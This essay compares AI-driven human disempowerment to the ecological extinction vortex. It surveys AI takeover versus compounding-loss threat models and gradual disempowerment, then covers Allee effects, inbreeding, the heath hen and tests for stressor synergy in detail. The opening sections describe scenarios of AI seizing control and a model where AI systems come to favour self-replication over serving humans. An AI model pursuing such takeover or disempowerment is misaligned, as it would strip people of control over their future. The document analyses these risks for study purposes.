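# Human disempowerment by AI modelled as an extinction vortex

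## What is being compared

Researchers who study the worst that artificial intelligence (AI) could do to humanity disagree about the form a catastrophe would take. AI systems might seize control in one decisive event, as in a coup. Or humanity might decline like an endangered species, with each loss making the next more likely until the population can no longer recover. Conservation biologists call this second pattern an extinction vortex, and they have four decades of theory and field records on it. Some writers on AI describe a similar pattern in human affairs, mostly without the biology, in which people lose their livelihoods, protective institutions weaken, and the next harm meets less resistance. How much of the biology applies to people depends first on what kind of ending one has in mind.

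### Three endpoints

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a phrase Bales (2025) adopts in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. The definition covers human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. These outcomes differ in who survives and what the survivors can still do, so an argument for one is not by itself an argument for another. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints for this reason.

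Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. A disaster that killed billions but left some survivors would not be extinction. Even if the survivors could not reproduce, humans would not strictly be extinct until the last of them died. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors.

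In an irreversible collapse of civilisation, some people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to organise, produce and rebuild that a viable future requires. Civilisation could recover without restoring present-day states or technologies. A collapse could also last for centuries and still be reversible, so people living through one would find it hard to tell whether recovery was impossible or had not happened yet.

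Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to command resources or influence what happens to it. It becomes an existential matter once humanity also has no realistic means of regaining that ability. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive, perhaps numerous and well off. Delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people often hand decisions to machines and institutions while keeping the power to take them back. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of humans might use AI to seize power, which would leave some humans in charge and disempower the rest.

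*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a large 2023 survey of AI researchers that combined two of these endpoints, asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the question's wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%, but those figures don't show how many were thinking of extinction. The difference matters a lot for a comparison with the extinction vortex, because in ecology the quantity that falls is population size, and the process ends when it reaches zero. If the quantity that falls is human influence, the process could end with billions of people alive, and "extinction" would be a metaphor.

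### Loops that amplify and loops that correct

Reinforcing feedback is a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of a bank run, taken from the sociology of self-fulfilling beliefs. Depositors who think a bank is failing withdraw their money, which weakens the bank and leads more depositors to withdraw, so even a sound bank can fail. Balancing feedback is a loop in which a change provokes a response that counteracts it. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when the room cools and off when the room is warm enough.

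Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, terms that can be confusing because positive feedback is often the destructive kind. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), for instance, describes a cascade in which economic, political and cultural losses of power amplify one another, and calls this destabilising loop "negative feedback", although the standard term is positive feedback.

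A reinforcing loop causes runaway change only if it is strong enough relative to any balancing loops that work against it. Suppose each job lost in a town reduces spending enough to eliminate another half a job. An initial loss of 100 jobs then causes 50 more losses, then 25, and so on, until the total settles at 200. If each lost job instead eliminated at least one other, the losses would continue until something else stopped them.

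An extinction vortex is a process in which a population's decline causes changes that speed up its further decline, until it dies out. The biologists Michael Gilpin and Michael Soulé coined the term in 1986 (Bradshaw 2008, *The extinction vortex*). Hunting or habitat loss may start the decline, but once the population is small, its size does further damage. It may become inbred, for instance, or a run of bad years that a large population would survive may wipe it out. Ecologists use the term Allee effect for a fall in individuals' survival or reproduction when their population becomes small or sparse. *Scaling the extinction vortex* (Williams, McRae and colleagues 2021) examined records of 35 vertebrate populations that observers had followed until they disappeared, and found that the populations declined faster and fluctuated more as extinction approached. The idea is tempting for AI because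 the pressure that begins a decline need not be the one that completes it.

In the takeover model, AI systems cause a catastrophe by seizing control in a decisive event. In the compounding model, the catastrophe comes from several losses that reinforce one another, and no AI system needs to seize control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes much the same distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

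### What a threat model is for

Both are threat models. Bales uses the term for a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. A threat model describes a possible route without forecasting that events will follow it. Bales compares this to how NASA prepares for a space mission by looking for failures plausible enough to deserve study or prevention, without having to show that any of them will occur. A team at RAND, an American policy research organisation, took a similar approach. One of its members writes in Scientific American that the team doubted the value of the probabilities that forecasters attach to extinction by AI, often between 0 and 10 percent by 2100. The team instead set out to detail how AI could cause extinction, and did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as enough.

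A simple threat model can be a chain of boxes and arrows. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has one for the gradual loss of control, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people are displaced from economically viable jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Each arrow is a separate claim, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. For example, even good evidence that AI displaces workers does not show that governments would let those workers starve.

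Bales's threat model is also conditional. He assumes, without argument, that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for humans to engage with it, and that no AI agent pursues unbounded goals. He also concentrates on how things might go wrong, so he sets aside possibilities such as AI strengthening cyber defence more than attack. This is a fair way to explore a danger, but it doesn't yield a probability. The model also includes little balancing feedback by design, so its small role there isn't evidence that such feedback is weak.

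### Whether anyone has made the comparison before

Apparently no one has yet applied the extinction vortex or the Allee effect by name to humanity's prospects under AI. Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the open web had found no such work as of December 2026. The comparison therefore joins two literatures that developed separately. Evidence about dwindling bird populations applies to human society only to the extent that someone can show the same structure there. Several works do come close to making the comparison, one of them very close.

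Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model humans and AI systems as two populations that affect each other's growth. An AI system in the model can spend all its resources on replicating itself, or it can use some to provide a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call alignment. Natural selection can favour helping humans because AI systems that share the same technology may fail together, and humans may choose to restore the helpful ones first. If the human population shrinks, humans are less able to restore AI systems, so AI systems benefit less from helping them. Selection then favours less help, and the human population shrinks further. The same feedback can work in reverse when the human population grows.

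That is an extinction vortex with humans as the endangered species, though it isn't called one, and it requires AI systems that can recover from failures on their own. If they depend wholly on human repair, their dependence acts as a balancing loop. A human decline leaves the AI systems exposed to every shock, so their numbers fall, they do less harm, and under the model's assumptions the human population never reaches zero. If AI can repair itself and grow without people, chance may determine the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, differing only in when random failures struck, and in 52 percent of them humans got onto the path of lasting growth within ten human generations. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They also assume the effect of AI activity on human population growth instead of deriving it from wages, food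 or anything else, so the model shows that such a loop is coherent but not whether it exists.

Other work that borrows from biology is less closely related to the extinction vortex. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses the Allee effect by name, but applies it to a population of AI agents, which multiply only above a critical number. *Communicating extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI) interaction models based on the Drake Equation* (2021) applies the effect to alien civilisations. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) compares human skills to the genes of bacteria that live inside a host. These bacteria lose genes for functions the host performs, and in one species the count fell from about 4,300 to 580. In the paper's model, the number of people stays the same, but those who delegate to AI stop practising and lose skills. Because learning builds on existing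 skills, a deep enough loss becomes almost impossible to reverse.

The science writer Henry Gee applies ideas from conservation biology to human numbers, but he stresses genetic and demographic causes. He argues that limited genetic diversity and falling populations put *Homo sapiens* on course to disappear within 10,000 years. Publishers Weekly, reviewing his book *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire*, found this warning unpersuasive. In Scientific American he adds the idea of an extinction debt, meaning future extinctions that past damage has already made unavoidable.

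The extinction vortex has been extended from animals to institutions before. *Semi-natural habitats in the European boreal region* (Herzon, Raatikainen et al., 2022) proposed a "socio-ecological extinction vortex" for northern Europe's meadows and wood-pastures, which last only as long as people manage them, usually by mowing or grazing. As these habitats shrink, farmers find less use for them, policymakers and researchers pay them less attention, agricultural courses drop them, and the public forgets that they need management. Each of these changes makes the others worse. The paper had to replace the number of animals with a different quantity, the area under appropriate management. Extending the vortex to AI also requires choosing what is in decline, and it isn't obvious whether that should be population, income, political influence or the capacity to respond to threats.

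Herzon and colleagues offered their vortex as a proposal and called for research to test whether its loops operate as described. One case in their evidence from six countries suggests that the loss of pasture is not inevitable. In 1988 the Swedish parliament required that all cattle have access to pasture in the growing season, and Sweden has kept its pastures in use to a degree exceptional for the region. In Finland, by contrast, the area of pasture halved in two decades.

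### Four views and three disagreements

The takeover model and the compounding model are two of four competing views of whether and how AI might lead to catastrophe. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) defend a third, in which human influence would fade because the economy, culture and states no longer needed human labour and thought. This process is as slow as compounding, but it results more from replacing people than from damage, and institutions might keep running very efficiently while serving people less and less. The fourth view is that societies would push back and recover. Jedlička supplies much of the case for expecting resistance, objecting that leading accounts of gradual catastrophe contain only reinforcing feedback and depict a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. However,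 he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off serious social conflict.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether there is a point of no return, usually well before the worst outcome, after which people could no longer reverse a decline from within. The second is whether, in the data, the losses worsen one another or merely happen at the same time. The third is whether shrinking human numbers belong in the loop. If they do, the likeness to an endangered species is close to literal. Otherwise, disempowerment by AI and the vortex share only a pattern of feedback, and extinction would need a separate explanation.

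## How a small population's decline feeds itself

In a 1986 chapter on minimum viable populations, or how many animals a population needs to last, Gilpin and Soulé argued that the problems of a shrinking population make one another worse. Some later writers use the term "extinction vortex" almost entirely for genetic damage, but Fagan and Holmes (2006) point out in *Quantifying the extinction vortex* that the original idea also included bad weather, bad luck and failures of behaviour.

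Gilpin and Soulé described four vortices. The R and D vortices damage a population through its growth rate and its distribution across the landscape, while the F and A vortices damage it through its genes.

### Bad luck in small numbers

Demographic chance is luck in individual births and deaths. Robert (2011), in *Petites populations et vortex d'extinction*, imagines an annual plant that leaves an average of 1.3 surviving offspring before it dies, so that a large population grows by about 30% a year. But a single plant might leave none. If the number of survivors follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for such random counts), the descendants of one plant have about a 58% chance of eventually dying out. If the population starts with ten equally healthy plants, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 0.4%.

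Caughley (1994), in *Directions in conservation biology*, calculates how much chance in births and deaths would affect the growth of a mammal population expected to grow by about 35% a year. With 500 animals, growth would be between 27% and 44% in about 19 years out of 20. With ten animals, the range would run from a 19% fall to more than a doubling.

Environmental chance is year-to-year variation in conditions, such as a drought or a hard frost, that affects all the animals at once. It changes the growth rate of a large population about as much as that of a small one. In one arid part of Australia, the plants available to grazing animals varied between 8 and 1,150 kilograms a hectare within four years. By Caughley's figures, a red kangaroo population would grow by about 49% a year at the top of that range and shrink by about 77% a year at the bottom.

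Variation also lowers long-run growth. A population that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 40% the next has an average yearly change of +5%, but it is 10% smaller after the two years. Caughley reports the biologist Russell Lande's approximation that the long-run growth rate equals the average yearly rate minus half the variance of the yearly rates.

The R vortex (r is the usual symbol for the growth rate) starts with a disturbance. Suppose a hard winter halves a population. The survivors are few enough for individual luck to matter, so growth becomes more erratic. A run of male births or one poor breeding season then cuts numbers again, which makes growth more erratic still. But Caughley notes that mammal populations that crash for lack of food often end up with more females than males, which helps them recover.

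The D vortex concerns distribution. As a population thins out, it breaks up into separate patches. Each patch holds fewer animals, so it is more likely to lose them all, and an empty patch can't supply settlers to the others. In a simple model by the ecologist Richard Levins, local populations die out at a rate *e*, settlers colonise empty patches at a rate *m*, and the share of occupied patches settles at 1 − *e*/*m*. With *e* at 0.1 a year and *m* at 0.5, animals occupy 80% of the patches. If fragmentation raises *e* to 0.4, they occupy only 20%, and once *e* reaches *m* they eventually disappear from all of them. Movement between patches can also counter the decline, when migrants from a large group top up a failing one.

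### Inbreeding and lost variation

The F vortex is named after the geneticists' symbol for how inbred an animal is. Most animals carry some harmful gene variants that have little effect as long as the other copy of the gene is sound. As a population shrinks, relatives mate more often, so more offspring inherit the same harmful variant from both parents, and fewer of those offspring survive and breed. This loss, called inbreeding depression, shrinks the population further and makes matings between relatives even more common.

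Caughley cites a study of inbreeding in captive mammals from 38 species. The young of full siblings, or of a parent and its offspring, were on average a third less likely to survive early life than the young of unrelated parents. The reduction in survival ranged from zero in some species to 98% in one. Such close matings are rare in the wild, where animals often avoid mating with relatives. Some populations are even fitter after a period of inbreeding, because the most harmful gene variants have died out with their carriers.

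Small populations also lose genetic variety through drift, because chance helps decide which gene variants parents pass on. Geneticists often measure this variety by heterozygosity, the share of an animal's genes for which it carries two different versions. In an idealised population of N animals, heterozygosity falls by a fraction 1/(2N) each generation, so a population of ten loses 5% and a population of 50 loses 1%.

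Even a brief crash can greatly speed up the loss of genetic variety. A population that numbers 1,000 for nine generations and ten for one loses variety about as fast as a steady population of 92. The loops connect partly because, as *Genetic load and extinction in peripheral populations* describes, fluctuations in numbers make harmful variants more likely to spread through the whole population, which lowers survival and breeding and reduces numbers again.

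Even so, one bad generation usually does limited genetic damage. Caughley writes that numbers must stay low for several generations before the inbreeding loop becomes apparent. Robert stresses that the damage can outlast a recovery in numbers. The American bison, for example, fell from more than 60 million to 750 in the late 19th century and now numbers several hundred thousand, but a species cannot quickly regain genetic variety that it has lost everywhere. A few newcomers can dramatically improve the health of a single isolated population, but only if the species survives elsewhere.

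*Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue* reports an experiment that exposed populations to a challenging environment for six generations. All the genetically diverse populations survived, but several that had been through an earlier crash died out. The paper tentatively attributes these extinctions to inbreeding and lost genetic variety.

In the A vortex, the population loses its ability to adapt. Natural selection works poorly in small populations, so mildly harmful mutations can spread to every member, a process called mutational meltdown. Robert describes how this might stay hidden for a long time. If the number of nesting sites limits a population, harmful mutations can gradually reduce how many young each female has without shrinking the population. Numbers begin to fall only when births no longer make up for deaths, and from then on the genetic damage and the decline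 speed each other up.

A small population also produces fewer helpful mutations, which Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026) call "mutational drought" in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*. In their main example, a population below about 3,700 enters the vortex even in a stable environment, and at that size the drought matters 85% as much as the meltdown. If the environment also changes, even so slowly that fitness takes about 6,000 generations to fall by a tenth, the critical size rises to about 4,700 and the drought matters more. For humans, 6,000 generations is well over 100,000 years, so this loop has little to do with a danger people expect within decades.

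Biologists have long disagreed about how often genetics determines whether a small population goes extinct. Lande (1988) argued in *Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation* that births, deaths and their fluctuations are usually a more immediate concern for wild populations. Frankham (2005) reviewed the controversy that followed in *Genetics and extinction*, and Mawass and colleagues still consider the size of the genetic contribution an open question. A comparison with human society doesn't depend on the answer, because a population can enter a vortex through behaviour alone.

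### Allee effects and the threshold

Animals often do better in larger groups. They find mates more easily, hunt together, or are too numerous for predators to eat them all. In *Pushed Beyond the Brink*, Roth and Schreiber (2014) list these among the common causes of Allee effects.

In a component Allee effect, some part of survival or reproduction, such as mating or the survival of young, suffers when a population is small or sparse. Some invertebrates on the sea floor release their eggs and sperm into the water, and when the animals are sparse, too few eggs may meet sperm. This need not slow the population's growth, since the young that do hatch may have more food and space. In a demographic Allee effect, overall growth per head falls as the population shrinks, even after any such compensation. Vancouver Island marmots, large burrowing rodents from western Canada, appear to show this effect.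 As their colonies emptied, the remaining marmots roamed farther and spent less time feeding, and the population's growth rate fell along with its size.

Demographic Allee effects can be weak or strong. With a weak effect, a small population grows more slowly than a larger one but still grows. In laboratory experiments in the 1930s, a lone pair of flour beetles produced fewer young per female than a slightly larger group but still multiplied. With a strong effect, growth turns negative below some population size, called the Allee threshold. The spongy moth, a forest pest spreading across North America, has such a threshold. Females of the spreading strain cannot fly, males often fail to find them where moths are scarce, and small colonies ahead of the main invasion tend to die out on their own.

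A mating model used by Roth and Schreiber shows how a threshold arises. Suppose there are always as many females as males, half the females find a mate when there are ten males, and each mated female leaves two daughters. Ten females then produce ten daughters, and the population holds steady. With five of each sex, only a third of the females mate, and the next generation is a third smaller. In that generation only a quarter mate, and numbers fall by half, even though each mated female still leaves two daughters.

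The standard equation for a strong Allee effect is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

Here N is the number of animals, t is time in years, and dN/dt is the rate at which N changes, in animals per year. K is the carrying capacity, the largest number the habitat can support in the long run. A is the Allee threshold. The constant r scales the rate of change, and equals the yearly rate at which a population very close to zero would shrink.

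The first bracket stands for crowding. It is close to 1 when animals are few and reaches zero when N equals K, so it acts as balancing feedback. The second bracket is the Allee effect, which is positive above A and negative below it. The population can therefore settle at K or at zero. It could also stay at exactly A, but the slightest push would send it up or down from there. With r = 0.1 a year, K = 1,000 and A = 100, the equation gives these results:

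| Animals (N) | Change per year | Change as a share of N |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | +6.4 | +4.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 | −1.5 | −1.8% |
| 40 | −2.3 | −5.8% |
| 20 | −1.6 | −7.8% |
| 10 | −0.9 | −8.9% |

A population of 80 animals would grow by about 7.4 a year without the second bracket, but the bracket makes it shrink. Each halving takes less time than the one before. The population takes about 19 years to fall from 80 to 40, about ten to fall from 40 to 20, and about eight to fall from 20 to ten. The number of animals lost each year peaks when about 49 remain and then drops only because so few are left, so someone who watched only the yearly losses might think the danger was passing.

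The equation also shows why removing the original cause may not be enough. Suppose the population fell to 80 because people destroyed half its habitat. If people then restore all of it, K rises from 1,000 to 2,000, but the population still shrinks by about 1.5 animals a year because space no longer limits it. To recover, it needs either more animals from elsewhere or a lower threshold, for example through help with finding mates.

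### Extinction from above the threshold

In the equation, whether a population survives depends only on whether it starts above or below A, but a real population that starts above A can fall below it by chance. With the numbers above, a population of 150 should grow, but a single year that kills 40% of the animals leaves 90, and after that the population declines even in ordinary years. Some researchers have proposed that a mix of Allee effects, inbreeding and bad luck could explain the extinction of the Neanderthals.

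Luck can also save a population that would otherwise be expected to die out. Roth and Schreiber simulated the mating model 10,000 times from each of a range of starting densities, varying how much good and bad years differed. Larger swings between years made survival more likely for populations that started at low densities, since a few good years could lift them back over the threshold, but less likely for those that started at high densities.

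This version of the model let populations grow without limit. The outlook is worse once Roth and Schreiber add crowding, because a population with a strong Allee effect can then persist only if the fluctuations are small enough. If they are large enough to carry it down to very low numbers from any starting point, it is certain to die out eventually, however large it was at first. When chance is involved, a threshold is therefore better read as a range over which the odds of recovery change than as a line between populations that will recover and those that won't.

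Chance is also needed to complete the extinction, because in the equation the number of animals shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. A real population is a whole number of animals, and the last few die through the same individual bad luck that can wipe out a healthy population of ten.

### The heath hen

The best-known example of such a decline is the heath hen, a kind of prairie chicken that lived along the east coast of the United States. It was so common and cheap in colonial times that it was known as poor people's food. Colonists hunted it heavily, and by about 1870 (or, by some accounts, the 1840s) it survived only on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts. Poachers and feral cats kept killing birds there, and by 1890 only 120 to 200 remained.

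In 1908 conservationists obtained a reserve on the island, and a hunting ban protected the birds. Their number grew from around 100 to about 2,000 by 1916. During that year's nesting season, a fire swept across roughly a third of the island. Accounts often give a loss of 80%, which would have left about 400 birds, but they also put the survivors at 150. A hard winter followed, and goshawks moved onto the island and hunted the remaining birds. The ornithologist Edward Howe Forbush put the number alive after that at fewer than 100.

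Any recovery after this was short-lived. Most of the surviving birds were males, and disease killed more of them in the following years. The last recorded hatching was in 1924. At the start of 1927 there were 11 males and two females, and by the end of that year only a handful of males remained. From December 1928 observers saw just one bird, a male known as Booming Ben. He was last seen on 11 March 1932.

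Most of these events were shocks from outside. Hunters, cats, the winter and the goshawks would have killed birds whether the population was growing or shrinking, and an infection can arrive in a population of any size. The clearest feedback loop came from the surplus of males. The fire came when hens were on their nests, which probably explains why more males survived. With few hens there were few chicks, and the extra males injured hens and damaged eggs in aggressive attempts to mate. The imbalance also sped up the loss of genetic variety. By a standard formula that Caughley gives, a population of 11 males and two females loses variety as fast as one of about seven birds with equal numbers of each sex.

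Inbreeding may have been a second loop, but the evidence for it is weaker. Museum specimens show little genetic variety. However, the island may never have held more than several thousand heath hens, so they could have lost their genetic variety long before the fire. Some captive males had undeveloped testes, though a poor diet or captivity could also have caused that.

The fire is harder to classify. It came from outside the population, but earlier events had made it more destructive. Hunting had confined all the remaining heath hens to one island, where a single fire could reach most of them. As in the R vortex, an earlier decline had made the next shock worse. People trying to protect the birds had also suppressed the smaller fires that normally kept the undergrowth down, so there was more to burn.

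Nobody can work out how many birds each cause killed, and Fagan and Holmes left the heath hen out of their statistical study of extinctions because knowledge of it is too incomplete. Its story illustrates how a vortex might work but doesn't prove that one occurred. Caughley had a broader doubt. He thought the theory of small populations had done little to save endangered species in the wild because it treats smallness, an effect, as a cause. In his view, conservationists first need to find out what is driving the numbers down. Robert agrees that studying the vortex is useless if the original pressures continue, but adds that the problems of small numbers can persist after those pressures have gone.

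The heath hen's history gives some support to both. About 100 birds were alive in 1908, and once people stopped hunting them, their numbers grew about twentyfold in eight years, or about 45% a year if the counts are right. That growth is hard to reconcile with a fixed Allee threshold above 100. After the winter of 1916–17, there were again about 100 birds. Hunting was still illegal and the reserve was still there, but this time most of the birds were male, disease soon followed, and the population died out.

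## How ecologists model and test interacting stressors

Fire, a hard winter, goshawks and disease all struck the heath hen within a few years. Two such stressors, or harmful pressures, usually do more harm than one, even if neither changes the effect of the other. To test whether stressors interact, ecologists therefore compare their combined harm with the harm expected if they did not interact. Ecologists call this expectation a baseline or null model, and their choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion.

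### Three baselines

Suppose one stressor alone kills 40% of a population and another alone kills 50%. The additive baseline sums the two effects and predicts that 90% will die. The multiplicative baseline applies the second stressor only to the animals that survive the first. Of every 100 animals, 60 survive the first stressor and half of those survive the second, so 70% die.

Suppose an experimenter applies both stressors and 80% die. Ecologists call the interaction synergy when the joint effect is larger than the baseline predicts, and antagonism when it is smaller, so 80% mortality is synergy on the multiplicative baseline and antagonism on the additive one.

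*Concurrent anthropogenic stressors affect plant–soil systems with different plant diversity levels* (2025) tested the effects of up to eight simultaneous stressors on plants and soil. It also used a "dominative" baseline, which assumes that the strongest stressor overrides the others and so would predict a 50% death rate here.

The right baseline depends on how the stressors work. The multiplicative baseline suits stressors that act independently, since some animals killed by one would have died from the other anyway. The additive baseline makes sense if the stressors kill different animals, but it can give impossible totals, such as 130% mortality from two stressors that kill 60% and 70% alone. The dominative baseline fits stressors that kill the same weak individuals.

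A claim that mass unemployment and failing institutions would do more harm together than apart also needs a baseline. Choosing one is harder than in ecology because the harms are measured in different units.

Synergy is also easy to confuse with reinforcing feedback. *Synergies among extinction drivers under global change* (Brook, Sodhi and Bradshaw, 2008) defines synergy as a total effect greater than the sum of the separate effects, but also uses the word for harms that reinforce themselves. In one of its examples, pollution makes it harder for a seashore worm to fertilise its eggs, especially where the worms are sparse. This is synergy between pollution and low density, but it becomes a feedback loop only if the failed fertilisation leaves fewer worms, which then have even more trouble reproducing.

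### How common synergy is

Brook and colleagues argue that estimates based on single threats understate the danger to most species. Clearing part of a tropical forest, for example, breaks up what remains, and tree deaths and damage can be three times as high near the edge of a fragment as in the interior. Logging trails let hunters in, and the drier forest burns more easily. These are plausible ways for one harm to cause others, but they don't show that the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects.

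In an experiment on rotifers, which are microscopic water animals, populations that faced warming, harvesting and broken-up habitat together declined up to 50 times faster than populations that faced one of these alone. If the three stressors were equally harmful, the additive baseline would predict a decline only three times as fast, so this looks like strong synergy. However, the ratio also depends on which single stressor is used for comparison, and nearly any combination would give a large ratio if that stressor did almost no harm alone.

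*Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems* (Crain, Kroeker and Halpern, 2008) pooled 171 experimental studies of two or more stressors in seas and along coasts. The effects were additive in 26% of the studies, synergistic in 36% and antagonistic in 38%. The overall effect was synergistic, but effects tended to be synergistic in single populations and antagonistic in whole communities of species.

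More recent work gives less support to synergy. Schäfer, Baikova and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Biodiversity Loss on Freshwater Ecosystem Functions*, pooled 51 records, mostly from small experiments lasting less than 90 days. They could largely predict the stressors' joint effects from their separate effects, both on the number of species or other groups of organisms and on ecosystem functions such as leaf decay. For ecosystem functions, however, 14% of cases showed antagonism.

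Their analysis also found that the same loss of species went with a larger loss of function when more stressors were present. Counting synergies would not reveal this form of compounding.

Capdevila, O'Brien and colleagues published the largest study of wild animals, *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss*, in February 2026. They analysed at least ten years of counts from each of 3,129 vertebrate populations, covering 1,281 species, and compared the trends of populations under several threats with those expected from adding the threats' separate effects. They added these effects on a logarithmic scale, so what they call additive is multiplicative for the animal numbers themselves. If one threat would shrink an otherwise stable population by 10% a year and another by 20%, their baseline predicts a joint decline of 28% a year.

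Depending on the threat involved, 78% to 89% of the combinations in the global analysis were additive. The rest were antagonistic, and none were synergistic. Capdevila and colleagues did find synergies when they analysed amphibians separately, mostly in combinations involving disease, exploitation (such as hunting and fishing) or invasive species, but only 83 of the populations were amphibians.

This is weaker evidence against synergy than it seems, because the researchers classed a combination as additive unless the data pointed fairly clearly to something else. The uncertainty was large. For example, populations that faced pollution, climate change and disease together had the fastest estimated decline, at 16.7% a year, but the plausible range ran from a 31.6% fall to a 1% rise. Averaging over many places may also have hidden local synergies.

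The records showed only whether a threat was present, not how severe it was. *Reconciling Variability in Multiple Stressor Effects Using Environmental Performance Curves* (2025) found that a small change in a stressor's level can greatly change how it interacts with another, so results from an experiment at one level may be a poor guide to effects at another.

Many assessments can't find synergy because they assume there is none. *Safeguarding marine protected areas from cumulative effects*, a 2025 review, found that 76.6% of the assessments it covered considered only additive effects. On present evidence, synergy occurs but is probably not the usual case, so anyone who claims it for a particular pair of harms, including those in the compounding model of AI catastrophe, has to show it.

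### Ruin by simple addition

Harms can be ruinous without synergy. Capdevila and colleagues also estimated how the threatened populations would have fared without particular threats. Removing exploitation helped the most, but the typical population still declined. Reversing the decline required removing at least three threats at once, such as habitat loss, climate change and exploitation. The calculation assumes that the threats caused the declines.

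With a threshold, simple addition can even wipe out a population. The Allee equation from the previous section shows how, though the numbers here are an illustration and not data. Take the same population, with r = 0.1 a year, a carrying capacity K of 1,000 and an Allee threshold A of 100. Growth per head is fastest at 550 animals, halfway between A and K, where it equals

0.1 × (1 − 550/1,000) × (550/100 − 1) = 0.2025 a year

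A large population can survive an added stressor that kills animals at a rate of 0.11 a year, because over a wide range of sizes it would otherwise grow faster than that. A second stressor of the same strength raises the extra mortality to 0.22. This exceeds the population's fastest possible growth rate, so the population shrinks whatever its size.

| Extra mortality per year | Where a large population settles | Threshold |
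|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.11 | about 854 | about 246 |
| 0.22 | 0 | none, since it shrinks at every size |

The two death rates add together without synergy. But if an ecologist measured the final number of animals instead, the stressors would appear strongly synergistic. Either stressor alone reduces the population by about 146 animals, so the additive baseline predicts a loss of about 292 from both, whereas the actual loss is all 1,000.

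Under both stressors, the population falls from 1,000 to 700 in about four years. It then takes about 24 years to reach 400, and might seem to be stabilising, before it drops to 100 in another 13 years. After about 35 years in total, it falls below 246, and removing one stressor is no longer enough to save it. Five or six years later, it falls below 100, and even removing both is not enough.

The compounding model could therefore be right about the danger even if no two harms from AI made each other worse. But this would hold only if society has a threshold of this kind, which the equation assumes without evidence.

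### Looking for the vortex in the records

To test whether real populations behave as the vortex theory predicts, Fagan and Holmes searched databases, journals and other scientists' files for wild vertebrate populations monitored every year until they disappeared. They found only ten: two mammal, five bird, two turtle and one salmon. Each record covered between 12 and 21 years. They analysed the salmon separately, partly because that population had started about a hundred times larger than the others.

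They first confirmed that the time a population had left depended on the logarithm of its size, so doubling the number of animals adds a fixed number of years instead of doubling the time left. But this pattern would appear without a vortex too. A population that shrinks by a steady 20% a year halves about every three years, so starting with twice as many animals delays extinction by about three years.

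A better test is whether the decline sped up, and it did. Each population's last drop to extinction could exaggerate this trend, so Fagan and Holmes repeated the analysis without that drop. Their fitted line then shows populations falling by about 10% a year ten years before extinction and about 18% a year two years before. Year-to-year fluctuations also grew, although Fagan and Holmes note that the final drop may account for much of that growth.

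It is less clear that small numbers caused the acceleration. If they did, population size should predict well how fast a population was declining. But its effect was only borderline, and the number of years left before extinction, which nobody can know in advance, was a better predictor.

The African wild dogs in the sample fell from 26 animals to extinction within a year, and disease may have been an important cause. An epidemic could produce a sudden final drop without an extinction vortex. Fagan and Holmes had no genetic data, so they could show that the declines fit the pattern expected of a vortex but not that a vortex caused them.

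They also reported that populations of the same size had fewer years left if they were counted in the last nine years before extinction than if they were counted earlier. This difference follows partly from how the counts were divided, because any population counted ten or more years before its extinction had at least ten years left.

Williams and colleagues repeated the analysis with their 35 populations of 32 species, some of them from Fagan and Holmes's collection, using records that covered 10 to 48 years. The acceleration and growing swings they found were strongest in small-bodied species. Large animals tend to live longer and spread their breeding over many years, so one bad season does them less harm.

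The bigger sample makes a fluke less likely, but 71% of the populations were birds and almost all the species lived on land. Ten of the records had gaps, and the worst was missing more than four-fifths of its yearly counts.

### The missing survivors

Both studies include only populations that died out, which is a more basic problem. If a thousand populations rose and fell purely by chance, with no feedback, a few would disappear, and these would tend to be the ones that had a run of bad years at the end. Someone who collected only their records would see declines that steepened towards extinction, and might mistake this for a vortex.

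Fagan and Holmes acknowledge that their sample can't show how extinction risk depends on population size. Williams and colleagues say they can't identify a size below which extinction is inevitable, or tell whether conservation can save a population already in a vortex.

Answering those questions requires studying populations that became just as small and survived. The southern white rhinoceros was down to about ten animals around 1900. Caughley reports that it grew to 120 by 1930 under strict protection, and people later moved animals from this population to many parts of southern Africa.

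Human intervention can also remove a population from the sample. The last wild population of California condors fell from more than 50 birds to 12 in 11 years before managers captured the survivors for breeding, so nobody knows what would have happened to them in the wild. A history of collapsed societies has the same selection problem if it leaves out societies that survived similar troubles.

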